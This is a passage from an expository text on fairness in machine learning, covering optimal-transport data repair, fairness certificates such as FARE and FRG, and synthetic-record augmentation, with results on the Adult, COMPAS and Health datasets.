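Groups of different sizes, such as 40 women and 60 men, cannot be matched one to one. The repair can replace each person's values with the average of their matches' values, which makes the groups coincide only roughly. It can also split each record into weighted copies, one for each match, which makes the groups coincide exactly. Del Barrio and colleagues compared both options with repairing one feature at a time on the Adult dataset. They trained two classifiers on five numeric features from the original records, then repaired the records of 2,500 people in the test set.

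| Repair of the test records | Logistic regression: error | Ratio | Random forest: error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6% | 0.50 | 16.8% | 0.48 |
| One feature at a time | 21.3% | 0.94 | 21.5% | 1.09 |
| Joint, averaged matches | 21.8% | 0.94 | 22.7% | 1.10 |
| Joint, split records | 20.8% | 1.00 | 20.5% | 1.00 |

The ratios have margins of error of about 0.1, so the result of one-at-a-time repair was statistically indistinguishable from parity. The coin-flip problem seems to have done little harm here. But both classifiers had learned their rules before the repair, so they couldn't have learned to use the combinations of feature values it left behind. A flexible classifier trained on the repaired records might have learned to use them.

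Barycentre repair is still in use, and newer work is mostly about computing the barycentre more efficiently. In *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (2026), repair raised the selection-rate ratio of a logistic regression on Adult from 0.509 to 1.013. *Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Scalable and Regularized Barycenter Computation* (2025) compared six methods on the same dataset and found a clear trade-off between accuracy and equal selection rates for the sexes. Without repair, accuracy was 80.8% and one sex's selection rate was almost twice the other's. Four of the methods brought the ratio to between 0.93 and 1.01 at an accuracy of about 79.3%. The other two kept accuracy above 80% but left ratios of 1.25 and 1.46, where a value above 1 means that some of the original disparity remains. The loss of 1.5 points is substantial because the unrepaired classifier was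 only about 5 points above Adult's 76% baseline.

### Random repair

Partial repair has a less obvious weakness, which del Barrio and colleagues found in the geometric version. Suppose one group's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and the other's from 50 to 60. If the groups are the same size, a full repair gives both groups scores from 25 to 35. An 80% geometric repair gives one group scores from 20 to 30 and the other scores from 30 to 40. The groups are much closer together, but a threshold of 30 still separates them perfectly, so a classifier can be exactly as unfair as before.

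They instead propose random repair, which replaces each person's features with their fully repaired values with probability λ and otherwise leaves them unchanged. At λ = 0.8, about 80% of each group has repaired scores, which range from 25 to 35 and have the same distribution in both groups. The total variation distance between the groups, which is the largest difference in probability that their distributions assign to the same event, is at most 1 − λ. This is 0.2 here, so no classifier that uses only these features can have a demographic parity gap above 20 percentage points.

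There is no similar limit on the ratio. A classifier that accepts only scores above 50 would accept the 20% of the higher-scoring group whose records the repair left unchanged, and nobody from the other group. The gap is 20 points, within the limit, but the ratio is 0. Random repair also treats people with identical records differently by chance.

On Adult, logistic regression needed random repair at a strength of 0.3 for the confidence interval of the ratio to reach 0.8, with an error of 20.7%. With geometric repair, it needed a strength of 0.55, and the error was 21.4%. The random forest needed a strength of 0.5 with either method, and its error was 19.3% with random repair and 20.8% with geometric repair. At higher strengths, though, geometric repair gave the random forest the better ratio.

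Langbridge, Quinn and Shorten (2024), in *Optimal Transport for Fairness*, make the features independent of the protected attribute only among people who share some permitted attribute, such as level of education. A follow-up, *Overcoming Representation Bias in Fairness-Aware data Repair using Optimal Transport* (2024), argues that this removes illegal discrimination, leaves differences that the permitted attribute explains, and requires smaller changes to the data. The result depends on which attributes count as permitted. If Duke Power had repaired its records separately for people with and without a diploma, the full effect of its diploma rule would have remained.

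### Choosing the changes by optimisation

The repairs so far change features and leave labels alone. Calmon, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, change both, and let the user say which changes are acceptable. Their method looks for a table of probabilities. For each combination of protected attribute A, features X and label Y, the table gives the chance of replacing the features and label with each possible new pair X′, Y′. The best table solves

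$$\min\ \Delta\big(P_{X',Y'},\,P_{X,Y}\big)$$

subject to

$$\left|\frac{\Pr(Y'=y\mid A=a)}{\Pr(Y'=y\mid A=b)}-1\right|\le\varepsilon \quad\text{for all } a, b, y$$

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta\big((x,y),(X',Y')\big)\mid A=a,X=x,Y=y\big]\le c \quad\text{for all } a, x, y$$

The method minimises Δ, which measures how far the new data as a whole differ from the old, so that a model trained on the new data stays useful. The discrimination constraint limits how much the groups' label rates can differ. For the firm, the men's hiring rate is twice the women's, so the left side of the constraint is at least 1. Setting ε to 0.25 would guarantee that the lower hiring rate in the repaired labels is at least 0.8 times the higher one.

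The user sets a penalty δ for each kind of change, and the distortion constraint limits the average penalty separately for every type of person. Without this constraint, the method could replace each record with a random one from the whole population. That would give perfect parity and leave the overall distribution unchanged, but the records would no longer describe the people they belong to.

For suitable choices of Δ the problem is convex, so a standard solver can find the best table if one exists. When none exists, the user at least learns that the two demands conflict. On COMPAS, with c = 0.25, Calmon and colleagues found no solution once ε fell to around 0.2.

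In their main COMPAS example, with ε = 0.1 and c = 0.5, the penalty was 1 for moving someone to the next category of age or prior offences, and 2 for changing a label from "reoffended" to "did not reoffend". A penalty of 10,000 effectively ruled out larger jumps and changes of label in the other direction. The recorded reoffending rate fell from 59.3% to 40.4% among Black men and from 43.0% to 40.4% among white men, and the women's rates, 39.3% and 36.7%, did not change. Most of the repair thus consisted of relabelling Black men who had reoffended, much as massaging would, though it also moved some people under 25 into the next age group. (The reported settings and results don't quite fit together. A penalty of 2 and a limit of 0.5 should let at most a quarter of the "reoffended" labels change, but the fall among Black men implies almost a third.)

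The method changes labels, so it can change the ratio in a dataset's labels, which feature repair cannot do. Oldfield and colleagues found that it raised this ratio from 0.360 to 0.816 on Adult and from 0.788 to 0.906 on COMPAS. But the constraint applies to the repaired labels, and it carries over to the classifier's decisions only if the classifier predicts those labels' probabilities well and may use the protected attribute. Without the attribute, the repaired features must contain all the information about the labels that the attribute would have provided. Adding this requirement makes the problem non-convex, so a solver may miss the best solution.

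In the published version, *Optimized Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, Calmon and colleagues trained classifiers with ε set to 0.05 and 0.1. Logistic regression and random forests both came close to those targets on held-out COMPAS and Adult records, with some loss of AUROC. On COMPAS the loss was greater than with learned fair representations, a rival method that replaces the features with new ones that need not keep the original meaning. On Adult, that method with its recommended settings reduced the disparity only slightly.

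The size of the table is the main practical limit. The table needs an entry for every combination of values, and the data must contain enough people with each combination. Calmon and colleagues used three features for COMPAS and two for Adult, after sorting ages into broad bands. Ten features with five categories each would have almost ten million combinations.

### New applicants need the same repair

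A classifier trained on repaired features selects groups at equal rates only if the features of the people it classifies have been repaired in the same way. Suppose the employer learns a threshold of 600 from the repaired test scores and then applies it to the raw scores of new applicants. The employer will accept 31% of the women and almost none of the men, as it would have without the repair.

An organization that publishes a repaired dataset must therefore publish the repair too, and rely on users to apply it to every applicant's data. All the repairs described here also depend on the applicant's group, so users need to know each applicant's protected attribute when they make a decision. These requirements remove much of the appeal of repairing the data once, before release.

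To repair a new applicant's score on a single feature, the user can look up the score's rank in the stored distribution. Repairing several features jointly is harder because an optimal matching covers only the people in the original data. *A Consistent Extension of Discrete Optimal Transport Maps for Machine Learning Applications* (De Lara, González-Sanz and Loubes, 2021) extends the matching to a continuous map that agrees with it on the original points and, under certain conditions, converges to the true optimal map as the sample grows. The user then has to solve a small optimisation problem for each new applicant. Calmon and colleagues' method averages over a new applicant's unknown label and then redraws their features at random, so the same person could apply twice and get different results.

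Langbridge and colleagues use a small sample to design a repair for a much larger archive. The repair works only if the archive follows the same distribution as the sample. Future applicants must follow it too, and fairly small changes can make the repair fail. If the men's mean score rises from 400 to 425 after the publisher has designed the repair, their repaired mean becomes 512.5 while the women's stays at 475. A threshold of 475 then accepts 69% of the men and 50% of the women, a ratio of 0.72, which fails the four-fifths rule.

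## Certificates that cover every classifier trained on the data

A certificate is a proved bound on the disparity of every classifier that uses a dataset. Testing a few classifiers cannot replace a certificate, because users may train different ones, and some users may want to discriminate. Feature repair relied on the idea that a classifier cannot treat groups differently if its inputs contain no information about group membership. Certificates extend this idea to inputs that contain a little of this information.

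### Selecting people and guessing their group

Any selection rule can also be used to guess each person's group. The firm's rule "no break, hire" selected 30 of the 60 men and 10 of the 40 women. Suppose someone who cannot see the sex column guesses that everyone the rule selects is a man and everyone it rejects is a woman. The guess is wrong for half of the men and a quarter of the women. The balanced error rate is the average of the two groups' error rates, here (0.50 + 0.25)/2 = 0.375. Because both groups count equally, guessing "man" for everyone gives a balanced error rate of 0.5, however few women there are.

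Now let p be the selection rate of the advantaged group and β that of the disadvantaged group. The guess errs on a share 1 − p of the advantaged and a share β of the disadvantaged, so

$$\text{balanced error rate} = \frac{(1-p)+\beta}{2} = \frac{1-\text{gap}}{2}$$

The demographic parity gap is therefore 1 − 2 × the balanced error rate, which for the firm is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. The rule with the largest gap is the one that predicts the group with the lowest balanced error rate.

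The total variation distance, which limited the gap after random repair, is exactly this largest gap, because a classifier can select the people in any set of feature values. So

$$\text{largest possible gap} = d_{TV} = 1 - 2 \times \text{lowest balanced error rate}$$

Del Barrio and colleagues prove the second equality. If nobody can predict group membership with a balanced error rate below 0.45, no classifier can have a gap above 10 percentage points, whatever it is trained to predict.

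### A test for the four-fifths rule

The legal rule concerns the ratio, so Feldman and colleagues looked for a similar result about ratios. Their theorem is that a dataset admits a classifier with a disparate impact ratio of 0.8 or less if and only if somebody can predict the group with a balanced error rate of at most

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\beta}{8}$$

The proof again treats selection as a guess that a person is in the advantaged group. If the ratio β/p is at most 0.8, then p is at least 1.25β. Substituting this into the formula for the balanced error rate shows that the rate is at most the threshold, (1 − 0.25β)/2. Conversely, if a predictor's balanced error rate is at or below the threshold, a classifier can select everyone the predictor guesses to be in the advantaged group. Here β is the share of the disadvantaged group that the predictor mistakes for members of the advantaged group.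 The same algebra gives p ≥ 1.25β, so the ratio is at most 0.8.

The theorem leads to a test:

1. Train a classifier to predict the protected attribute from the other features, giving the two groups equal total weight.
2. Measure its balanced error rate.
3. Estimate β from the dataset and compute 1/2 − β/8.
4. Certify the dataset if the balanced error rate is above this threshold.

If β is uncertain, the tester uses the lowest plausible value, which raises the threshold and makes the test harder to pass. For the first step, Feldman and colleagues adapted a support vector machine to minimise a smoother penalty, because minimising the balanced error rate exactly is computationally intractable.

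The researchers tried the test on original and repaired versions of Adult, German Credit and the firefighters' records, with three kinds of classifier. Classifiers trained to predict the dataset's own label had a ratio above 0.8 on almost every version that passed. The few exceptions were very close to the threshold, and the researchers attribute them to errors in the estimate of β. These results are encouraging, but they cover only ordinary classifiers trained for one task, while the certificate is supposed to cover all classifiers.

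### Why a dataset can pass and still allow a low ratio

Suppose the disadvantaged group's selection rate in a dataset is 0.3, so the threshold is 0.5 − 0.3/8 = 0.4625. Suppose also that 1% of the disadvantaged group and 2% of the advantaged group hold a rare licence, and that the other features reveal nothing about group membership. The best predictor guesses "advantaged" for licence holders and "disadvantaged" for everyone else. It is wrong about 98% of the advantaged group and 1% of the disadvantaged group, so its balanced error rate is 0.495. The dataset passes easily because this rate is above the threshold, but an employer who hires only licence holders would select the disadvantaged group at half the rate of the advantaged group, a ratio of 0.5.

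The test fails here because β is a property of a classifier, not of a dataset. The employer selects 1% of the disadvantaged group, so the correct threshold for that rule is 0.49875, and 0.495 is below it. Del Barrio and colleagues restate the theorem with the classifier's own selection rate. *The cost of fairness in classification* (Menon and Williamson, 2017) shows that a classifier can violate the four-fifths rule with a balanced error rate arbitrarily close to 0.5. Feldman and colleagues noticed that their bound becomes uninformative as β approaches zero. They warn that an employer could exploit this by interviewing many applicants from the protected group without hiring them, which lowers β and makes discrimination harder to detect.

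The bound on the gap has no such problem. The total variation distance in the example is 0.01, and the employer's gap is indeed one percentage point. For the ratio, del Barrio and colleagues derive a lower bound that depends on the selection rate:

$$\text{ratio} \ge \frac{1}{1 + d_{TV}/\beta}$$

With a distance of 0.1, a classifier that selects 40% of the disadvantaged group must have a ratio of at least 0.8. For one that selects 5%, the guaranteed minimum is only 0.33. Feldman and colleagues' certificate is therefore valid for classifiers that select at least the share β that the tester assumed. It does not cover more selective ones, such as a classifier that fills a few places from thousands of applicants.

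Menon and Williamson found a measure that does match the ratio exactly. It replaces the equal weights in the balanced error rate with 4/9 for the advantaged group's errors and 5/9 for the disadvantaged group's. A classifier satisfies the four-fifths rule exactly when

$$\tfrac{4}{9}(1-p) + \tfrac{5}{9}\beta \ \ge\ \tfrac{4}{9}$$

The employer's rule correctly fails, because its score of 0.441 is just below 4/9 (about 0.444). The weights don't depend on β, and standard learning algorithms can search for the classifier with the lowest score. But a rule that rejects everybody scores exactly 4/9, so a dataset passes for all classifiers only if no rule scores lower than that. This requires every combination of feature values to be at least 0.8 times as common in the disadvantaged group as in the advantaged group. No realistic sample could establish this for a combination that only ten people have.

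### When the best predictor is one nobody tried

Even the bound on the gap requires knowing the lowest balanced error rate that any predictor could achieve. A tester who trains one predictor learns only that the lowest rate is no higher than the one observed. Feldman and colleagues assume an optimal predictor and note that a better classifier makes the test more sensitive.

In the earlier coin-flip example, two features are always equal in one group and always different in the other. If all four combinations are equally common, a linear support vector machine gives both features zero weight and makes the same guess for everyone. Its balanced error rate is then 0.5, so the dataset passes, even though a decision tree that checks one feature and then the other predicts the group perfectly.

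This problem also affects fair representation learning, in which an encoder replaces each person's features with new values, called a representation, and users train their classifiers on the representations. Many such methods train one neural network as the encoder and a second, the adversary, to predict the group from the encoder's output. The adversary may fail to predict the group only because it is weak. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2023) cites several earlier studies in which this kind of training often greatly overestimated the fairness of the representations.

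### How FARE finds the best predictor

FARE (short for "fairness with restricted encoders") avoids the search for the best predictor by making the representation very simple. The encoder puts each person into one of k cells and gives everyone in a cell identical values. Within a cell, no classifier can tell people apart, so the best predictor of group membership just guesses the group that has the larger share of its members there. Its balanced accuracy, which is one minus the balanced error rate, is

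$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \max\big(p_0(z_i),\, p_1(z_i)\big)$$

where p₀(zᵢ) and p₁(zᵢ) are the shares of the two groups in cell i. Suppose three cells hold 50%, 30% and 20% of the women and 40%, 30% and 30% of the men. The best balanced accuracy is (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.3)/2 = 0.55, so the largest possible gap is 2 × 0.55 − 1 = 0.10. A classifier reaches it by selecting only the people in the third cell.

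To choose the cells, Jovanović and colleagues use a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the records on one feature at a time. Each final branch is a cell. An ordinary tree looks for splits that separate positive from negative labels. Theirs minimises

$$(1-\gamma)\,\text{Gini}_y + \gamma\,(0.5 - \text{Gini}_s), \qquad \text{Gini} = 2p(1-p)$$

For Gini_y, p is the share of positive labels in a cell, and for Gini_s, p is the share of one group. The first term is small when nearly everyone in the cell has the same label, and the second is small when the cell is evenly divided between the groups. A higher γ gives more weight to hiding the group.

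The true shares in each cell are unknown, so the method has to allow for sampling error. It does this in three steps, each with its own portion of the data:

1. From the training records, it bounds the overall size of each group.
2. From records that played no part in building the tree, it computes a confidence interval for the group mix in every cell, and takes the least favourable end.
3. From a third set of records, it bounds how many people fall into each cell, and so the average over all cells.

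The chances of error in the three steps add up to 5%, so the final bound holds with 95% confidence for every classifier, without any assumption about the shape of the data.

Jovanović and colleagues tested one representation on Health, a dataset of about 218,000 patient records in which the protected attribute is being over 60. A neural network trained on the representation predicted an index of patients' illnesses with 79.3% accuracy and a gap of 26.2 percentage points. The certificate was 39.1 points. They then trained 24 other classifiers, 12 for accuracy and 12 to be as unfair as possible, and all had gaps below the certificate. Some of those trained for accuracy were less fair than the original neural network. Testing a representation with a single type of classifier can therefore underestimate the disparity, even when no user intends to discriminate.

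On the California portion of ACSIncome, where always predicting the more common label is 64% accurate, the experiments varied the maximum number of cells under three settings. The last column below is derived from the certified gap, since a classifier is sure to satisfy the four-fifths rule if the share of the disadvantaged group it selects is at least four times the gap.

| Setting | Maximum cells | Accuracy | Measured gap | Certified gap | Selection rate needed to ensure a ratio of 0.8 |
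|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 3 | 73.5% | 0.001 | 0.028 | 11% |
| Fair | 50 | 77.7% | 0.004 | 0.082 | 33% |
| Balanced | 8 | 80.0% | 0.057 | 0.113 | 45% |
| Balanced | 50 | 80.5% | 0.049 | 0.191 | 76% |
| Accurate | 50 | 81.2% | 0.058 | 0.303 | 80% |

More cells preserve more information but loosen the certificate, partly because each cell contains fewer people, which widens the confidence intervals. In the last row, the certificate does not help with the ratio, because any classifier that selects 80% of the disadvantaged group already passes the rule.

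Certificates can also be far above the gaps that ordinary users would see. When Jovanović and colleagues used representations of the Health data to predict other diagnoses, two of the five tasks had certificates of 0.43 and 0.57, although the measured gaps were at most 0.05. Certificates are higher partly because they allow for sampling error and partly because they must cover the worst classifier. More data reduces only the first part of the difference. At the most lenient fairness settings, the accuracy of FARE's best classifiers was within 1.5 points of that of classifiers trained on the original features.

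### Certificates since FARE

FARE computes a bound after building a representation, so a user who wants a particular limit has to try different settings. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lets the user choose both the largest acceptable gap and the confidence level. Its method, FRG, reserves some records and uses the rest to train an encoder, which can be a neural network. It then trains an adversary to predict the group and measures the adversary's gap on the reserved records. If the upper end of the confidence interval is within the user's limit, FRG releases the encoder. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution. It doesn't test a second candidate on the same records, because repeated attempts would eventually produce a pass by luck.

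Luo and colleagues compared FRG with six other methods on Adult, Health and the Californian part of ACSIncome, training each method 20 times per setting. With a permitted failure rate of 10%, FRG kept within the limit in at least 90% of runs, and it returned a solution at least 90% of the time. Four of the uncertified methods met the limit on validation data but often broke it on test data for the same task. They had overfitted, which means that their fairness depended on quirks of the records used to develop them. FARE also kept measured gaps within the limits, but its certificates were often several times larger than the limit the user wanted. (Twenty runs are few for checking a 10% failure rate: two failures would be compatible with a true rate of about 30%.)

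FRG's tighter limits depend on the assumption that its adversary is close to the best possible one, which FARE was designed to avoid. If a user finds a better predictor than the adversary, the guarantee may not hold. Luo and colleagues considered bounds that do not need this assumption but found them too loose to be useful. FARE is therefore safer against a determined discriminator, but FRG may be more useful when the publisher needs a small limit and is confident that the adversary is close to the best possible one.

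Other recent work offers narrower guarantees. *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (2025) leaves group membership in the representation but encodes it so that no logistic classifier can extract more than a set amount. This limit does not apply to decision trees. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) bounds how strongly a learned representation depends on the protected attribute, and extends the result to classifiers that users substitute for the original. As the sample grows, the bound tightens towards the dependence that remains in an ideal representation, which may not be zero.

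Sohn, Lin and Song (2026), in *Task-tailored Pre-processing*, argue that removing all information about the group from the features is stricter than necessary. A prediction is computed from the features, so it can never be more strongly related to the group than they are, and it may be much less so. For instance, a height column reveals a good deal about sex, but a classifier trained to predict loan repayment might hardly use it. They therefore change the data only until a reference model's predictions are sufficiently unrelated to the group, and then derive conditions under which other models trained on the changed data also become fairer. These conditions concern models that minimise prediction error, so they don't protect against someone who uses the height column to discriminate.

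### What certificates assume

A certificate applies to the population from which the publisher drew the data. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) prove in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that no useful representation can guarantee demographic parity for every population. For any classifier that accepts some people and rejects others, one can construct a population where it accepts everyone in one group and rejects everyone in the other, which gives a gap of 1 in acceptance rates.

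That is an extreme case, and smaller changes have a limited effect. If each group's feature distribution moves by a total variation distance of at most s, the largest possible gap rises by at most 2s. A certificate of 0.113 would become 0.213 if both groups moved by 0.05. Synthetic data needs a similar allowance for the difference between generated records and real people. A change only in the relative sizes of the groups does not raise this limit, because the gap compares rates within each group. But a publisher rarely knows how much its users' applicants will differ from its own data. *From Fragile to Certified* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) bounds the disparity over all populations within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the data, but only for one classifier at a time.

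As with the feature repairs, users must apply the same encoder to new applicants and train only on its output. FARE's tree doesn't need to know a person's group, which is a practical advantage over those repairs. FRG's encoder may take the protected attribute as an input. With either method, adding one more column can invalidate the guarantee. Lechner and colleagues prove that two sets of features can each be harmless alone but allow complete unfairness together. In the coin-flip example, two agencies could each publish one of the features with a perfect certificate, and anyone who joined the two datasets could identify every person's group.

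Most certificates cover demographic parity only. FARE can also bound differences in false negative rates if the same procedure is run on people with the positive label, but the result then holds only for that label. Lechner and colleagues show that this restriction is hard to avoid. Suppose two different tasks concern the same population, and the groups' base rates differ in at least one. Then no representation can allow perfect accuracy on both tasks and also guarantee equalised odds for every classifier.

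A certificate covers only the groups that the publisher named. A certificate for sex gives no assurance about race, and separate certificates for sex and race give none about Black women. Jovanović and colleagues extend FARE to several groups by bounding the gap for every pair and dividing the permitted chance of error among the pairs. Three groups need three bounds and ten groups need 45. The certificate is weakest for the groups with the fewest records because their confidence intervals are widest.

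## Adding synthetic records for small groups

Augmentation adds synthetic records to the real ones when a group has few records and more cannot be collected. For example, a firm that interviewed few women ten years ago cannot go back and interview more. The user trains an ordinary classifier on the enlarged dataset and should test it only on real people's records.

### How to make a new record

The best-known method is SMOTE, the synthetic minority oversampling technique, which dates from 2002. Its inventors had rare outcomes in mind, not small groups. SMOTE picks a record x from the scarce subset, picks one of that record's nearest neighbours x_n in the same subset, and places a new record at a random point between them:

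$$x' = x + u\,(x_n - x), \qquad u \text{ random between 0 and 1}$$

Suppose one hired woman has 4 years of experience and a test score of 60, and her neighbour in the data has 8 years and a score of 80. With u = 0.25, SMOTE creates a record of a hired woman with 5 years and a score of 65. A variant, SMOTE-NC, also handles categories such as occupation if the data have some numeric columns. Fair-SMOTE, from 2021, interpolates separately within each combination of group and label.

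Interpolation assumes that any point between the records of two hired women also describes a plausible hired woman, which can be wrong. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review, cites work in which synthetic points were often closer to real majority records than to real minority ones. Only 6 of the 71 studies it examined directly checked for this.

The alternative is a conditional generator, a model that learns the distribution of whole rows and can produce rows with chosen values, such as "woman, hired". CTGAN trains one neural network to distinguish real rows from generated ones, and another to generate rows that the first classifies as real. CART fits a decision tree to each column in turn and draws new values from the real ones in the matching branch. GReaT fine-tunes a small language model on rows written out as text.

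### Choosing what to balance

A dataset can have too few records from a group, or too few positive labels within the group. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (2026) treats both as sources of unfairness, but disparate impact depends mainly on the second. The firm that hired 10 of 40 women and 30 of 60 men needs 20 synthetic records of women to equalise its group sizes. If the generator preserves the women's hiring rate, 5 of these records will have a positive label, and the enlarged dataset will contain 15 hired women out of 60. The hiring rates remain 0.25 for women and 0.50 for men, so their ratio is still 0.5.

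Adding 20 hired women instead would give 30 hired women out of 60, the same rate as for men. In this firm, that one change also makes all four combinations of group and label equally large, because half of the men were hired. Usually these targets differ. Suppose a stricter firm hired only 4 of the 40 women and 12 of the 60 men:

| Target | Synthetic records needed | Women hired | Men hired | Ratio in the labels |
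|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 of 40 | 12 of 60 | 0.5 |
| Equal group sizes | 20 | 6 of 60 | 12 of 60 | 0.5 |
| Men's hiring rate for women | 5 | 9 of 45 | 12 of 60 | 1 |
| Half of each group hired | 68 | 36 of 72 | 48 of 96 | 1 |
| All four cells equal | 92 | 48 of 96 | 48 of 96 | 1 |

The last two targets need many more synthetic records and raise the overall share of positive labels from 16% to 50%. A classifier trained on this data will score everyone too high. *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness* (2026), which uses SMOTE and CTGAN on heart-failure data, notes that this is a particular problem when the predicted probabilities themselves matter.

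If a generator copied each cell's distribution perfectly, adding synthetic records would have the same effect as giving the existing records more weight. Turning 10 hired women into 30 triples their weight, which is the correction that Blum and Stangl proposed. Augmentation therefore has the same main weakness as reweighing. In the career-break example, the synthetic hired women will also have had no break, so a classifier will learn the same rule as before.

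Synthetic records can beat weights only if the variation they add helps the classifier to generalise. For rare outcomes, the evidence that it does is weak. In *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid* (2026), only 2 of 93 synthetic variants beat the best simple alternative, moving the decision threshold, on the Framingham heart dataset with logistic regression, and 90 made the predicted probabilities less accurate. But on another dataset, 54 of 87 variants beat the best simple alternative with one type of classifier.

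### What the comparisons found

Panagiotou, Roy and Ntoutsi (2024) made the widest comparison for groups in *Synthetic Tabular Data Generation for Class Imbalance and Fairness*. They tried five generators with the four targets in the table above on four datasets, with sex as the protected attribute. They trained XGBoost, a strong classifier built from many small decision trees, without the sex column and tested it on real records.

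They report the gaps between men's and women's selection rates but not the ratios, which can be estimated roughly from their other figures. Their AUROC of about 0.80 on Adult is very low for XGBoost, which suggests that they computed it from yes-or-no decisions instead of scores. If so, it equals the average of the true positive and true negative rates, and together with the accuracy it gives the share of people selected. About two-thirds of the people in Adult are men, so that share and the gap give each sex's selection rate. The last column below shows the estimated ratio.

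| Target (Adult) | Demographic parity gap, range over five generators | Estimated disparate impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Real data only | 0.178 | 0.34 |
| Equal group sizes | 0.148 to 0.162 | 0.28 to 0.34 |
| Men's label rate for women | 0.117 to 0.152 | 0.36 to 0.52 |
| Half of each group positive | 0.149 to 0.189 | 0.37 to 0.49 |
| All four cells equal | 0.161 to 0.194 | 0.33 to 0.46 |

Equalising the group sizes reduced the gap with every generator but did not improve the ratio. The added women mostly had negative labels, which seems to have led the classifiers to select fewer people of both sexes. Making all four cells equal widened the gap with four of the five generators, largely because the classifiers selected more people (about 30% instead of 21% with CART), while the ratio mostly stayed the same or rose.

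Giving women the men's label rate worked best on both measures and lowered accuracy by about one point. Even with balanced labels, the best disparate impact ratio, from CART, was only about 0.52, far below the four-fifths threshold. With CART, the gap between men's and women's false negative rates also rose from 0.059 to 0.109.

The other datasets provide weaker evidence. The gap was already small on German Credit (0.058) and on a dataset of credit card clients (0.023). On a Dutch census, the same target reduced the gap from 0.189 to between 0.155 and 0.175. One combination of generator and target reduced it to 0.090, but accuracy fell from 82% to 70%.

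Ronval, Nijssen and Bothmann (2024), in *Can Generative AI-based Data Balancing Mitigate Unfairness Issues in Machine Learning?*, equalised only the numbers of men and women. They used SMOTE, CTGAN and GReaT on German Credit and on graduate admissions data from Berkeley. Their baseline had no synthetic records, but they had already removed enough men to match the number of women, so the study compares ways of equalising group sizes and can't show whether equalising them helps. Most differences were not statistically significant, and no generator was consistently best. On German Credit, a random forest had a gap of 0.060 at baseline and between 0.043 and 0.062 when they added synthetic women to the full dataset. On the Berkeley data, SMOTE more than doubled the gap, from 0.177 to 0.398.

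The test records must be real, because a classifier can be more accurate on synthetic records than on real ones. When Ronval and colleagues trained a random forest only on GReaT's synthetic German Credit records, it was 77.2% accurate on other synthetic records but 69.5% accurate on real ones, where accepting every applicant would have been about 70% accurate.

The best number of synthetic records may also be smaller than any of these targets. In *FairUS*, Cohen-Inger, Rozenblatt and colleagues (2024) added CTGAN records to COMPAS in steps and measured the groups' error rates. The gap between the rates shrank at first, then grew again before the groups were equal in size. Their method searches for the best number of records to add for each label. In nine tests, it added 30% to the data on average, compared with 98% for two methods that equalise group sizes. One of those two, Fair-SMOTE, left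 a larger difference in error rates than no repair in four of the nine tests.

FairUS had the smallest difference in all nine (with one tie), but its accuracy figures are suspicious. On Adult, its accuracy rose from 84.7% to as much as 89.5%, while XGBoost reached 86.8% on real data in the Munich and Berlin study. The published algorithm scores candidates on the augmented dataset, so synthetic records may have made the test easier.

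*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* concludes that the effect of oversampling on group fairness is not settled. The comparative studies it found were all in health care. All but one reported smaller disparities after oversampling, and the other had mixed results.

### Why the smallest groups get the worst records

A generator has to learn to produce records of hired women from the hired women in the data. If there are only ten, augmentation cannot add information about hired women that those ten records lack. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) studies how unevenly this problem affects groups.

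They use "disparate impact" in a different sense from the legal one. They measure how much quality each group loses when synthetic records replace real ones. A generator has disparate impact in their sense if one group's loss exceeds another's by more than a chosen tolerance. A perfect copy of the firm's records would pass this test because no group loses anything, but its hiring ratio would still be 0.5.

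Their experiments used graphical models, which describe a dataset by recording which columns depend directly on which others. Most of these models limit the number of dependencies. Andrey and colleagues used artificial data with six yes-or-no columns, which let them vary a group's size and the complexity of its structure separately. With every non-private method, cutting the group from 50% to 10% of the records made its synthetic data worse than the other group's. Giving the group an extra dependency also made its synthetic data worse when the model was too simple to represent that dependency, and the two effects added up. Even a generator flexible enough for both groups did worse when the small group was also the complex one, apparently because it selected a structure that suited the majority.

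One response is to train a separate generator for each group. Andrey and colleagues tried this on US census data covering nearly 490,000 people, with about ten times as many white people as Black people. The table shows results for two generators: AIM, which can model fairly complex dependencies, and MST, which links the columns in a simple tree. The mismatch is the total variation distance between real and synthetic data, averaged over pairs of columns, in percentage points. The loss is the fall in AUROC, also in points, when an income classifier learns from synthetic instead of real records.

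| Generator | Mismatch, white men | Mismatch, Black men | AUROC loss, white men | AUROC loss, Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, one model | 3.2 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| AIM, one per group | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| MST, one model | 7.6 | 16.0 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| MST, one per group | 4.8 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 16.2 |

Separate generators made the synthetic data much more faithful for every group, especially Black men, but did not reliably produce better classifiers. With MST, the mismatch for Black men fell by more than half while their AUROC loss doubled. With AIM, the loss barely changed for Black men but fell from 1.5 to 0.8 points for Black women. Checking that synthetic records resemble a group therefore cannot replace training a classifier on them and testing it on that group's real records.

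Generators can also change a group's share of the records. Bhanot, Baldini and colleagues (2022), in *Downstream Fairness Caveats with Synthetic Healthcare Data*, used a neural generator called HealthGAN to make synthetic versions of intensive-care records. Black patients made up 9.9% of the real records but 6.5% of the synthetic ones, while the share of white patients rose from 71.2% to 75.5%.

### Privacy noise and small counts

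Many organisations release synthetic data to protect privacy, often with a guarantee called differential privacy. It requires that one person's record barely change what the organisation releases. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outputs of the release procedure M,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

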